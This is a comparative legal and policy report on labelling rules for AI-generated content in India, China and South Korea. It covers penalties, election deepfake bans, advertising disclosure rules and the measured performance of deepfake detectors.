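Section 79 of the Information Technology Act gives platforms a defence against lawsuits and prosecutions over users' posts. The first subsection exempts intermediaries from liability for other people's information, and the second sets the conditions. An intermediary must exercise due diligence. It must also either do no more than provide access to a communication system, or avoid starting the transmission, choosing who receives it, or selecting or changing its contents. The third subsection withdraws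 the protection from an intermediary that took part in the unlawful act, or that left unlawful material up once it knew of it. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this knowledge has to come from a court order or a government notice, so a user's complaint is not enough.

According to SCC Online's (2026) summary of Rule 4(1A), a large network counts as having failed in due diligence if it knowingly allowed or promoted synthetic content that breaks the rules, or failed to act on it. It is not quite clear whether "knowingly" also applies to the failure to act. If it does, a network has not failed in due diligence when its software simply misses a clip. That seems the better reading, since a network cannot act on a clip it has not noticed, and the rule requires only reasonable measures.

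Under Rule 7 of India's IT Rules, Section 79(1) stops applying to an intermediary that fails to comply, and the intermediary becomes liable to punishment under any law in force. The rule does not specify a penalty amount.

Suppose a network's software flags a fake clip of a bank's chief executive recommending a fraudulent investment, and the staff leave it up without a label. The network loses safe harbour, so it can no longer end a case early by pointing out that a user posted the clip. An investor who loses his savings can sue the network as well as the uploader, and the police can investigate both. The investor still has to prove that the network wronged him under ordinary law. A prosecutor would have to prove every element of an offence, such as cheating by personation, which carries up to three years in prison and a fine of up to 100,000 rupees.

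In India, an employee can also be liable. Every large network must appoint a chief compliance officer there, and Rule 4 makes that officer liable in proceedings over users' content if he fails to ensure due diligence, though he must have a hearing first. An employee who could stand trial will probably worry more about the rules than a company that faces only a legal bill.

Rule 7 doesn't make clear how much of its section 79 protection a platform loses when it mishandles an item. The platform could lose protection for that item alone or for everything its users post. The government took the broader view in a 2021 dispute about a different duty, when it told the Delhi High Court that Twitter had lost its immunity by failing to appoint the officers that the rules require.

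How much the labelling duty matters depends heavily on which reading is right. On the narrow reading, a network that carries an unlabelled but harmless video of an avatar reading the weather faces almost no legal consequence, because nobody has grounds to sue over the video. The sanction would matter only for harmful fakes, which Rule 3(3) mostly forbids anyway. On the broad reading, the weather video could expose the network to a defamation suit over an unrelated post. A court would probably hesitate to go that far, but no regulator decides the point in advance, so a platform finds out only when a judge accepts or rejects its defence, perhaps years after the upload.

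Platforms can now remove content with much less legal risk. Before 2026, a platform that screened users' videos had some reason to worry that this counted as "selecting" information, which would break one of the conditions of section 79. The amendment ended that worry by protecting removals. Bar and Bench notes that the amended rules also make clear that unlawful "information" includes synthetic content, so the older takedown duties apply to it too.

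Users are more likely to have their accounts suspended than to be taken to court. Under India's IT Rules, a platform that learns of forbidden synthetic content must act quickly, for example by removing the item or by suspending or closing the account, while preserving the evidence. It must also report offences where another law requires this, as with child sexual abuse material. The rules set no fine for falsely answering "no" when asked about AI, but a user who makes a fraudulent clip commits fraud whether or not the clip is labelled.

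Sixteen days after publishing the rules, the ministry corrected the warnings about these consequences. The Gazette of India's *Corrigenda* (2026) replaced a reference to the code of criminal procedure, which does not define offences such as fraud, with one to the criminal code, read together with the procedure code.

### China: penalties from other laws

The Chinese labelling measures set no penalties of their own, so the penalty for a breach depends on which other law applies. The measures cite four instruments as their basis: the Cybersecurity Law, the 2022 provisions on algorithmic recommendation, the deep synthesis provisions and the interim measures on generative AI. The deep synthesis provisions refer to other laws. The other three instruments lead to the penalties below.

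| Law | Breach that could fit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Interim measures on generative AI | A generator does not label its output | If no other law sets a penalty: a warning, public criticism or an order to correct. Suspension of the service if the company refuses or the case is serious |
| Algorithmic recommendation provisions | A platform finds unlabelled synthetic content and keeps distributing it | If no other law sets a penalty: a warning, public criticism or an order to correct. 10,000 to 100,000 yuan and a halt to updates if the company refuses or the case is serious |
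| Cybersecurity Law, as amended | A network does not stop or delete content that the law forbids | 50,000 to 500,000 yuan; 500,000 to 2 million if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious; 2 million to 10 million in the gravest cases |

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), it is the first revision since the legislature enacted the law in 2016. The amendment raised the maximum fine for a network that leaves forbidden content up from 500,000 yuan to 10 million yuan (roughly $1.4 million). In serious cases, the authorities can also close a website or app, revoke licences and fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each. DLA Piper (2025) attributes the higher fines for breaching general security duties partly to an effort to match those in China's data security and personal information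 laws.

Greenberg Traurig's *China's Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* points out that the amendment attached penalties to different breaches without changing the duties of network operators, so it did not create an offence of failing to label. The top fines that summaries tend to quote, such as 10 million yuan, do not necessarily concern content. The example in the National Law Review is critical infrastructure that loses its main functions.

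Liability in China depends mostly on whether the content is unlawful for some other reason. An unlabelled AI-generated landscape is not forbidden content, so the platform would probably receive a warning and an order to fix its system, with a fine of up to 100,000 yuan if it refuses. A fake photograph of an earthquake victim may be a rumour that disturbs public order, in which case a platform that leaves it up faces the higher scale of penalties. The amended law also lets officials apply the general grounds for leniency in Chinese administrative law, which cover minor breaches that a company corrects promptly before they do harm.

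A Chinese developer may also have bigger concerns than a fine. Suspending a chatbot for a month would cost a large service far more than 100,000 yuan, and the agencies that can order the suspension also handle the developer's next algorithm filing.

Individuals face different laws. Article 10 of the measures requires users to declare AI content, but there is no obvious fine for forgetting to declare a harmless picture, and the usual consequence would come from the platform's terms of service. Xu, who invented the story about the gambling celebrity, was detained under the public security law, which allows five to ten days' detention for spreading rumours that disturb public order. The person shown in a fake can also sue, because China's Civil Code forbids infringing another person's rights in their likeness by forging it with information technology. Labelling the fake does not by itself make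 it lawful.

### South Korea: an order first, then a fine

South Korea's AI Basic Act has a definite maximum, 30 million won, or about $20,000. Chambers lists three breaches that attract it under Article 43(1):

1. a company does not tell users in advance that its product uses generative or high-impact AI;
2. a foreign company above certain thresholds does not appoint a local representative;
3. a company does not comply with a corrective order from the ministry.

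South Korea's law does not allow an immediate fine for a missing label, but it does for failing to give advance notice that a product uses AI. Article 31(1) requires the notice, and the article's second and third paragraphs require marks on the output itself. A photo app that hides its use of AI from customers therefore risks a fine at once. If the app discloses this but puts no mark on a lifelike portrait, the ministry must first order it to add one, and can fine it only if it refuses. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* describes all fines as following ignored orders, which is right for labels but not for advance notice. It adds that the law imposes no criminal penalties.

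This order of severity is odd, because the app's customer usually knows or could guess that a picture he requested came from AI. A stranger who later sees it on a social network does not know, and the label would have helped him. For the sexualised pictures that Grok made in January 2026, xAI would have risked a fine for omitting the label only after ignoring an order.

The ministry was unlikely to issue even an order that month, because it had announced a grace period of at least a year that covers investigations, corrective orders and fines, according to Shin & Kim. The International Trade Administration mentions exceptional cases, and Digital Today reports that the ministry would investigate during the period only if serious problems occurred. A wave of sexual deepfakes of real people should qualify, but an advertising agency's tool that omits its watermark presumably would not. Without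 an order to disobey, a company faces almost no consequences under the Act for a missing label during the grace period.

The grace period on sanctions is due to end in January 2027, and the government had not extended it by 8 December 2026. On that day the Korea Enterprises Federation, an employers' group, asked for more time (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”*). It argued mainly that the transparency standards are still unclear and that the ministry has not settled the detailed rules on high-impact AI. A developer quoted in the federation's report worries about having to rebuild a system designed to meet the provisional standards.

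Companies do seem to be confused, although employers' groups can be expected to ask for delay in any case. Of 461 online queries that the ministry's help desk had received by late September, 212 concerned the transparency duties, according to 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*. If a start-up builds a portrait app on another company's model, for example, it is unclear which of them would get the order. Shin & Kim place the duties on the business that delivers the product to end users, here the start-up. The Federation of Korean Industries, another business group, reads the present law as binding both companies, as 박 (2026) reports in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*. A lawyer quoted by 조 would prefer to put the duty on the model's developer, which is technically able to embed an invisible watermark. A bill before a parliamentary committee would divide the labelling duty between the two.

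Other critics think the Act is already too lenient. Oh Byung-il, director of the Digital Justice Network, a civil society group, objects in an article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that it contains no outright prohibitions, unlike the European Union's AI Act. The fine would be less of a problem if the Act had prohibitions, but it relies entirely on a maximum fine of 30 million won, which is the same for a five-person start-up as for OpenAI.

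A foreign company that the ministry fines for ignoring an order may then have to appoint a local representative, and it can be fined again if it does not.

### South Korea's network act: damages for false information

Someone who posts a damaging fake in South Korea faces greater legal risk under a different statute, the amended Network Act. The amendment covers illegal, false and manipulated information, whether or not AI made it. The government approved its promulgation on 30 December 2025, and it took effect on 7 July 2026.

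The new liability has several levels:

- Anyone who causes damage by distributing such information online, deliberately or negligently, is liable to the victim. If the victim clearly suffered a loss but cannot easily prove the sum, the court may set damages of up to 50 million won, according to the Korean law firm BKL.
- Larger publishers can owe up to five times the loss. The Star's *South Korea strengthens law to curb spread of fake news* (2026) gives the threshold as 100,000 subscribers or an average of 100,000 views a month. The publisher must have acted for profit or with intent to cause harm, as JURIST's *South Korea enforces amended law on false and manipulated information* (2026) explains.
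- A person who distributes information more than twice after a court has found it false or manipulated faces a penalty of up to 1 billion won, about $656,000, according to Security Management's *South Korea Begins Enforcement of False Information Law*.

Suppose a video channel with 300,000 subscribers posts an AI-generated clip of rats in a real food factory to earn money from views. If the factory proves a loss of 200 million won, a South Korean court may award it up to 1 billion won. If the maker of the video tool left off the label and then ignored an order, it would pay at most 30 million won.

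A label would not decide the channel's case, because the test is whether the information is false and why the channel spread it. An "AI-generated" label might help the channel argue that it never meant to deceive anyone, but it would not stop the factory's losses. Nobody has a claim under the Network Act over an unlabelled AI video that contains no false information.

The Network Act's duties for large platforms apply to those averaging more than a million users a day, according to Financial News' *Fake news could be removed starting today* (2026). Shin & Kim's *Cabinet Approves Enforcement Decree Amendment to the Network Act to Curb Misinformation* (2026) calls these duties self-regulatory, while Asia Business Daily writes that large platforms must delete or block false and manipulated information. The difference matters when a platform is unsure about a clip. Critics cited in International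 IDEA's *Lawmakers approve controversial bill targeting fake news* (2025) fear that the law lets platforms and regulators, rather than courts, decide what is false, and gives platforms a reason to remove lawful posts.

### What the penalties encourage

In India, if a network's software estimates a 30 per cent chance that a clip is a fraudulent fake, the network gains little by leaving it up, because even a genuine clip is only one video among millions. If the clip is fake and someone loses money, the network may face a lawsuit without its main defence. Removing the clip in compliance with the rules carries no such risk and harms only a user who may never complain. Short removal deadlines make waiting even less attractive.

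In China, the network can also tell viewers that it suspects the clip is AI-generated, which takes little effort and keeps the clip online. But this notice satisfies only the labelling rules. The penalties in the Cybersecurity Law still apply if the clip turns out to be a forbidden rumour, so a cautious network may remove it anyway. In South Korea, any pressure to remove the clip comes from the Network Act.

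An AI developer in South Korea that finds watermarks inconvenient can weigh the cost of adding them against a fine of 30 million won, which is less than many software engineers earn in a year and trivial for a global company. Most well-known developers will probably comply anyway to protect their reputations, and an official order to correct a service would embarrass them. The companies least concerned about reputation, such as the operators of anonymous face-swapping sites, are also the least likely to pay the fine.

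India's sanction is too vague when an unlabelled video is harmless and could be very large when it is harmful. South Korea's is clear but small. It would make more sense to set a modest penalty for missing labels, scaled to the company's revenue, and to reserve the loss of safe harbour for platforms that knowingly leave harmful fakes up. South Korea could do part of this by adding the labelling paragraphs of Article 31 to the list in Article 43. In India, MeitY could amend Rule 7 to clarify that a platform loses protection only for the item concerned, but a new scale of fines would probably need an Act of Parliament.

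## Which stricter rules apply to elections and advertising?

In South Korea, an AI company that ignores an order to label its output risks a fine of up to 30 million won. A person who posts a realistic AI video to help a candidate shortly before a vote risks seven years in prison, even if the video has a label.

Elections and advertising attract stricter rules because the material is made to get people to act soon, and they may be unable to undo what they did. Voters who learn that a clip was fake after casting their ballots cannot change their votes. South Korean voters are also unusually exposed to online video. Lee cites a 2023 survey in which more than half of South Koreans relied on YouTube as their main source of news.

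The election rules are Korean and Indian, since China holds no competitive national elections. All three countries have rules or proposals for advertising.

### South Korea: a ban for 90 days, labels before that

South Korean politicians were early users of synthetic media. In the 2022 presidential race, Yoon Suk Yeol's campaign ran videos in which an AI avatar of him gave cheeky answers to questions, which voters in their twenties and thirties liked. Before the local elections that June, some of his party's candidates used such an avatar to make it seem that Yoon, by then president, had endorsed them. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026), the National Election Commission could do little because the election law set no penalty for this.

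A parliamentary committee took up the problem in November 2023 and at first preferred to allow AI material with a clear label. Members also discussed how much money AI could save campaigns. Then Jang Dong-hyeok, who now leads Yoon's former party, argued that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee moved towards a ban. It looked at California's 60-day restriction and took the 90-day period from a Korean rule that stops lawmakers from publishing reports on their own work before a general election. The difficulty of defining fake videos is a strange reason to ban them, because a mistake about what the term covers does far more harm when it can lead to prison than when it leads to a missing caption.

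Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act, in force since 29 January 2024, forbids anyone to produce, edit, distribute, screen or post AI-made sound, images or video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality" for election campaigning. The ban runs from 90 days before the vote until election day. The AI Basic Act uses almost the same words to describe output that needs a perceptible label, but only the election ban covers private individuals who make or repost such clips.

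The ninety-day period before the local elections of 3 June 2026 began on 5 March, according to the election commission's casebook for candidates (2026). Suppose a candidate for mayor wanted to publish a lifelike avatar of herself, with a large label, explaining her real plans for the bus network. She could lawfully have done so on 4 March, but it would have been a crime from the next day.

Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* described how the bill would treat labelled and unlabelled false content before the ban period. The table combines these rules with the ban.

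| When | Realistic AI campaign material | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier than 90 days before the vote | Labelled and true | Lawful |
| Earlier than 90 days before the vote | No label | Fine |
| Earlier than 90 days before the vote | Labelled but false | Ordinary offence of spreading false information |
| Earlier than 90 days before the vote | No label and false | Harsher penalty for the same offence |
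| Last 90 days | Any, with or without a label | Up to seven years in prison, or a fine of 10 to 50 million won |

In the last 90 days before an election, whether material is banned depends almost entirely on whether it is realistic and whether its purpose is campaigning. Before the 2025 presidential election, the election commission told Naver, Kakao and other online services that a video breaks the law if there is any possibility that voters will misunderstand it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. This strict view leaves little room for material that is only slightly misleading. In May 2026, for instance, thousands of people viewed an AI picture of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a by-election candidate, seen from behind in a Rebuilding Korea Party jacket and carrying shopping through a market. Cho's campaign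 denied making it. The picture showed nothing discreditable, but the ban would appear to cover it if a supporter made it to help Cho win.

### Many deletions, few prosecutions

The election commission mostly uses these rules to get posts taken down. The figures for the last three national election days are as follows.

| Election | Deletion requests over deepfakes | People police investigated | People police sent to prosecutors |
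|---|---|---|---|
| General, April 2024 | 384 by the day before the vote | Not stated | Not stated |
| Presidential, June 2025 | 10,510 | 26 | 3 |
| Local, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May | 87 | 26 |

The 2024 count comes from Asia Business Daily's *Illegal Election Campaigns Rampant Online*, the later deletion requests from the same newspaper's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*, and the police figures from 최 (2026), *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*. Deletion requests in 2026 almost certainly passed the total for the 2025 presidential election. They had stood at 8,832 on 20 May, so they were rising by about 212 a day, and at that pace they would have passed the 2025 total on 28 May, six days before the election.

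It is harder to say how much of the rise since 2024 reflects more fakes. AI tools improved greatly in those two years, but the commission was also looking harder, and since December 2025 it has had a 440-member team for false information and defamation. The elections also differ, because a presidential race has a handful of widely recognised candidates, while local elections have thousands, most of whom are unlikely targets for fakes.

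Very few posts lead to a criminal case. The police sent one person to prosecutors for roughly every 400 deletion requests in 2026, and deepfake suspects made up about 1 per cent of the 8,192 people they investigated over the local elections. Prosecutors had indicted 1,947 people by 3 December, when the six-month time limit expired (윤, 2026, *6·3 지선 선거사범 1947명 기소...당선자 138명*). Of those, 254 faced charges of smear campaigning, a category that does not separate deepfakes from other lies. Only the police investigated election crimes this time, so the number of people indicted over deepfakes can hardly exceed the 26 they referred to prosecutors.

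Some posts stay online after the commission requests their deletion. Across the four national election days from 2022 to 2025, the commission found 251,379 illegal posts of all kinds, not just AI-made ones. Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that 11,105 were still online despite the commission's requests, some after nearly four years, and that foreign platforms such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube were the slowest to comply.

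Korean news reports describe at least three different cases as the first under the law, because each involved a different step or rule:

- On 29 May 2025 the commission filed its first criminal complaint, against three people including YouTubers, over AI images such as candidates in prison uniforms, according to Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*.
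- In December 2025 a local branch of the commission in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each, which MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) describes as the first enforcement case. The commission itself imposed these fines, so they were probably for missing labels and not for breaking the ban, which is a matter for the courts.
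- In February 2026 the commission reported a would-be candidate for district mayor in Ulsan. He had posted a video in which an AI newsreader announced that *TIME* magazine had chosen him as the person to lead the district.

In the Ulsan case, the district court convicted the man on 3 December and fined him 2 million won under the clause that increases the punishment for false statements made with deepfakes (Segye Ilbo, 2026). He had already withdrawn from the race. A fine of 1 million won or more for an election offence also bars a person from standing for office for five years once the judgment is final. If he had posted the video four weeks later, within the 90-day period, the minimum fine would have been 10 million won.

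The most prominent "deepfake" case of 2026 led to charges that do not depend on the use of AI. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) summarises allegations that a campaign for governor of South Gyeongsang Province made AI videos to defame an opponent, with the help of public officials. Prosecutors indicted ten people. According to *박완수 도지사 캠프 관계자 등 10명 재판 넘겨져* (정, 2026), nine are accused of paying or receiving money for making promotional videos and three of interfering in the election as officials, with some facing both charges.

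### Objections to the Korean ban

On 1 October 2025, Open Net Korea, a group that campaigns for free expression online, asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the ban. The group's *Open Net Files a Constitutional Complaint Challenging the Deepfake Prohibition Provisions* (2025) points out that the rule applies regardless of whether the content is true, whether the person shown agreed to it and whether it has a label. Besides satire, the rule could prohibit a reconstruction of a proven event that nobody filmed, a video that explains a candidate's policies, or a video in which AI has only improved the weather. It could also apply to a voter who uses an invented face to campaign anonymously for fear of reprisals.

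The group relies on the court's earlier rulings, which treat freedom of political speech as the rule and prohibition as the exception. It adds that the election law already punished false statements before the ban, and that lawmakers should not criminalize a technique. Other lawyers at least partly agree. Verfassungsblog (2024) groups the Korean law with Singapore's as a "blanket" ban that relies on broad criminal provisions.

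Politicians complain about cost, since AI makes campaigning cheaper, which matters most to candidates with little money. Some also say the authorities cannot realistically police everything that supporters make on their own initiative. The commission says people often ask why it interferes with posts they made simply as fans.

The Ulsan case supports Open Net's point about existing law. The video appeared outside the 90 days, so the court convicted the man without using the ban. But the judgment came in December, six months after the election, which was too late to help people who had voted in June. The ban's main advantage is speed, because an official who wants a clip removed in the last week before an election only has to establish that it is realistic, AI-made and meant to win votes, not whether a rumour is true.

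A narrower rule would keep that advantage. Lawmakers could limit the ban to realistic depictions of real people made without their consent, and keep the labelling duty for everything else until polling day. The candidate could then publish her bus video, while the prison-uniform pictures would remain illegal. The rule would miss fake events that show no recognisable person, such as a riot at a polling station, but the offence of spreading false information could cover those.

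### India: 10 per cent labels for political parties

India's Election Commission has no special offence to enforce and instead issues advisories to parties. In May 2024, during the general election, it told parties to remove deepfakes from their accounts within three hours of learning about them. In January 2025, it asked parties to label AI-made campaign material with words such as "AI-Generated" or "Synthetic Content".

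A third advisory, on 24 October 2025, came shortly before the Bihar state election and two days after the IT ministry published its draft labelling rules. It did use the draft's figure. The label must cover at least 10 per cent of the visible area, or occupy the first 10 per cent of an audio recording, and on a video it must run along the top of the screen. The advisory also requires parties to:

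- name whoever is responsible for making the material, in the metadata or the caption;
- avoid material that misrepresents a person's identity, appearance or voice without consent in a way that could deceive voters;
- remove such material from official party accounts within three hours;
- keep records of their AI-made campaign material, including its creators and timestamps, for the commission to inspect.

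The ministry dropped its 10 per cent figure in February 2026, but this did not change the advisory, which the commission issued under its own power to supervise elections (Article 324 of the Constitution). The figure still appears to apply to parties and candidates. A party's AI video needs a banner across the top, while a commercial advertisement made with the same tool needs only a "prominent" label, which the agency can design itself.

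The advisory also lacks the exclusions for routine editing that the ministry later added. A cautious party that used AI to brighten a photograph of a rally could decide that it had "altered" the picture and cover a tenth of it with a notice. The commission could easily adopt the ministry's final definition, and voters would probably lose nothing.

Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and Puducherry held assembly elections in spring 2026, the first major state elections after the ministry's rules took effect. Parties then had two sets of duties. A party's three-hour limit starts when someone points out a misleading item on its account, while a platform's starts when it receives an official order. An anonymous page that supports a party without belonging to it has no duty under the advisory, so only the platform's rules apply there. This is a large gap, because a party can benefit from such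 pages while denying any connection with them.

Enforcement is also much softer than in South Korea. The commission can send a party a notice, reprimand a candidate or bar someone from campaigning for a few days. In theory it can suspend a party's official recognition for defying its lawful directions, but that would be far out of proportion to a label that covered 6 per cent of the screen instead of 10, so a party risks little from a small breach. The police can act if a fake breaks another law, but they could do so without the advisory.

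### Advertising in India: labels according to risk

Advertising rules usually put the disclosure duty on whoever publishes the material, which is simpler than working out which software made it. The first such rules came from platforms and covered political advertising. Rijo dates Google's disclosure rule for election advertisers to September 2023, and Google later added a similar requirement for AI-made product images. Since July 2026, advertisers have been able to state in Google's advertising systems whether an item contains AI material. One place Google shows the answer is a panel that viewers have to open from the advertisement's menu, which on its own would hardly meet India's requirement of a prominent label.

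The Advertising Standards Council of India, the industry's self-regulatory body, published draft guidelines on 12 May 2026 and took comments until 13 June. Rediff's *AscI Proposes Guidelines For Labelling AI-Generated Ad Content* (2026) describes three levels of risk.

| Risk | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| High | Advertisements that are illegal, infringe someone's rights, make misleading claims or otherwise break the council's code | Prohibited |
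| Medium | AI use that materially influences the consumer's decision | Label required |
| Low | Other uses of AI | No label |

The council regards AI use as misleading or harmful only if it raises expectations that the product cannot meet, exploits vulnerable people, shows unsafe situations or copies a real person's likeness without consent. The council wants to avoid "label fatigue", in which consumers see so many notices that they stop reading them.

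Unlike India's IT Rules, this approach covers AI pictures that show only a product. A picture of a leather bag could influence someone deciding whether to buy the bag. Under the draft, it would probably fall into the medium category, or the high category if the real bag were plastic. An advertisement for diet pills with an AI-made "after" photograph would also be in the high category, and no label would make it acceptable.

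At the lower end, the draft could mislead advertisers. Suppose a bank's advertisement shows a lifelike AI-generated crowd walking past a branch. The crowd influences nobody's choice of bank, so the council would ask for no label. But influence is irrelevant under the IT Rules, so if the crowd looks like real people, the video may still be synthetically generated information. A large social network would then have to label it. The council cannot waive that legal duty, so an agency that read only the guidelines might not expect the network to add its own notice.

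### South Korea's plan for advertisers

On 10 December 2025 the South Korean government announced that anyone who makes, edits and posts AI-generated photographs or videos as advertising would have to label them. It was responding to advertisements in which invented experts and deepfaked celebrities recommended products such as food supplements and diet pills. Users would not be allowed to remove the labels, and platforms would have to make sure advertisers complied. The government intended to change the law early in 2026.

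The plan addresses a weakness in the AI Basic Act, which does not stop a supplement seller from cropping the label off an AI-generated doctor. Under the plan, the seller would be responsible for what customers see.

The advertisers' duty appears not to have become law by early December 2026. Lawmakers were still proposing labelling changes to the Network Act in March and June. In November, Rijo listed the European Union, India, China and New York as the places that require an AI label on some advertisements, but not South Korea. A customer misled by a fake doctor could seek damages under the amended Network Act, but few people would go to court over a 40,000-won bottle of pills. A label would cost the seller almost nothing, and the platform could check for it before the advertisement ran.

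### China: presenters who are not there

China has a stricter rule for AI presenters in live-stream shopping, through which its online shops sell a great deal. Under measures from the market regulator and the Cyberspace Administration of China, in force since 1 February 2026, anyone who sells through an AI-generated person must keep telling viewers, prominently and throughout the broadcast, that the person is AI-generated. The general labelling rules require a two-second notice at the start, but an AI presenter can broadcast all night, and viewers who join later would miss the notice.

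An AI-made advertisement that is not a live broadcast falls under the general rules, so realistic pictures and voices need a visible label. Advertising law separately requires that viewers can recognise an online advertisement as one. A careful company would show both "AI-generated" and "advertisement", since neither label alone discloses both that AI made the presenter and that someone paid for the video.

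China's Advertising Law forbids endorsers to recommend goods they have not used, and labelling an AI presenter does not settle whether this rule applies to it. The law defines an endorser as a person or organisation, so an invented presenter is probably not one, leaving the seller alone responsible for claims about the product. If an AI presenter copies a real celebrity who consented, the celebrity is arguably the endorser and should have used the product.

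## Can unlabelled AI content be found, and what have regulators done about it?

An inspector can check whether an AI shopping presenter is labelled by watching the broadcast, but a fake clip posted by an anonymous account without a label or hidden mark is much harder to find. The platform has to rely on detection software, which in tests during 2025 and 2026 missed most fakes unless it also flagged many genuine files. China's regulators still report deleting millions of items, though few of their figures cover missing labels alone.

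### How a detector works

A detector is a program that gives a file a score for how likely it is that AI made it. Developers usually train it on large collections of genuine and AI-made files. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, sort video detectors into four families by the evidence they use:

- Traces in the pixels. Generators enlarge small pictures and remove noise from them, which leaves faint patterns that cameras do not produce.
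- General image features. A large vision model turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a small program learns which lists belong to fakes.
- Movement. The software compares successive frames and looks for changes that are rare in real footage.
- Meaning. A model that handles both pictures and language judges the scene, and may explain its answer in words.

The platform must choose a threshold score above which it treats a file as AI-made. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine files. A claim that a detector "catches 90 per cent of fakes" therefore means little without its false alarm rate, the share of genuine files it wrongly flags. Researchers also use AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine file. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100 per cent.

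### New generators and compressed files

Detectors do well on material that resembles their training data. They scored above 97 per cent on earlier collections of clean videos, partly because the genuine and fake clips differed in frame rate or file format, and the software could learn those differences instead of signs of fakery.

Liu and colleagues removed such clues from their test. They collected 10,000 videos, about 70 per cent of them made or altered with recent AI tools, and included footage of crime, disasters and war. They compressed each video between one and 20 times, copying what WeChat, WhatsApp, Xiaohongshu, TikTok, Instagram and X do to uploads, and ran 18 detectors on the results. When they set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of genuine videos, the best one caught 14 per cent of the fakes. Another detector caught 74 per cent at its normal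 setting but also flagged 44 per cent of the genuine videos.

Repeated compression badly weakened the detectors that read pixel traces. One fell from an AUC of 93 per cent to about 50 within five rounds. Another had dropped from 74 to 63 per cent on new generators and new subjects even before any compression. A platform that checks a clip on first upload should therefore do better than these results suggest, but probably still not well enough.

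Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, tested a situation closer to what a forger would do. They took the opening frame of each of 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and had nine generators continue the scene. Seven conventional detectors had reached AUCs of 68 to 99 per cent on public test sets, but averaged between 44 and 57 per cent on the new videos. Specially trained vision-and-language models detected 46 per cent of the fakes, but only 1.4 per cent after the researchers simulated how such clips spread on social media.

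Tests on still pictures give similar results. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports that, on 10,000 recent images, the best of 12 detectors caught 13.5 per cent of the fakes at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (Pirogov and Artemev, 2025) used more than 500,000 deepfake images and found that fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 60 per cent. Commercial products do better, though not well enough to trust alone. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) found that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy on deepfakes shared on social media in 2024, while open-source detectors lost about half their AUC.

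Images only partly made by AI are even harder to detect. OCPL cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on images made entirely by AI but 55 per cent on genuine images that AI had partly changed. A recording of a politician with one altered word would presumably pose the same difficulty.

Human moderators may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues showed 22 of their clips to 212 undergraduates and 13 AI specialists. The viewers were right about 55 per cent of the time, no better than if they had called every clip fake, and the specialists did no better than the students. In the study by Liang and colleagues, reviewers recognised only 41 per cent of the videos from ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 as AI-generated.

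### Indian voices and the WITNESS benchmark

India's constitution lists 22 languages, but most collections of fake speech contain few South Asian accents, so detectors may have been trained on few voices like those they have to judge. *IndieFake Dataset* (Kumar, Verma and More, 2025) contains 27 hours of recorded and synthetic English speech from 50 Indian speakers. Detectors performed worse on it than on an established collection of real-world fakes. *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM* (2026) extends the work from English to Indian languages, for speech from neural codecs, which are programs that compress a voice into a short code and rebuild it. A platform would still need to test its own software on, for example, compressed voice messages in Tamil.

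WITNESS objects to judging detectors by accuracy scores alone. Its benchmark (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*) also requires a tool to be explainable, accessible to the people who need it and fair across populations. The benchmark consists of six criteria and does not rank products. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* reports that 36 per cent of the cases its rapid response team analysed produced no reliable result, because of factors such as poor media quality or unrepresentative training data. These cases were suspicious clips that somebody considered important enough to send to experts, so the figure does not apply to ordinary uploads.

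WITNESS also worked with Microsoft and Northwestern University to build a conventional test set of more than 50,000 items. *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics* (2025) presents it as an answer to test sets that mostly covered older generators. Test sets become outdated again with each new generation of models.

### False alarms at a million uploads a day

Even a good detector makes many mistakes when most uploads are genuine. Suppose a network receives 1 million uploads a day and 5 per cent of them are synthetic. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the synthetic files and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the genuine ones.

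The network receives 50,000 synthetic files, and the detector flags 45,000 of them. It also wrongly flags 47,500 of the 950,000 genuine files, so more than half of its 92,500 flags are wrong.

The table shows the same calculation for a detector with fewer false alarms and for the best results in the two tests that used a fixed false alarm rate.

| Detector | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
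|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 5% | 45,000 | 47,500 | 49% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| Best on the videos of Liu and colleagues: catches 14.1%, wrongly flags 1% | 7,050 | 9,500 | 43% |
| Best on the images in *LAION-Mobile*: catches 13.5%, wrongly flags 5% | 6,750 | 47,500 | 12% |

Cutting false alarms from 5 to 1 per cent improves the reliability of a platform's flags far more than catching the last few fakes would. The share of synthetic uploads matters just as much. If that share rose from 5 to 20 per cent, the detector in the first row, unchanged, would make 180,000 correct flags and 40,000 wrong ones, so 82 per cent of its flags would be right.

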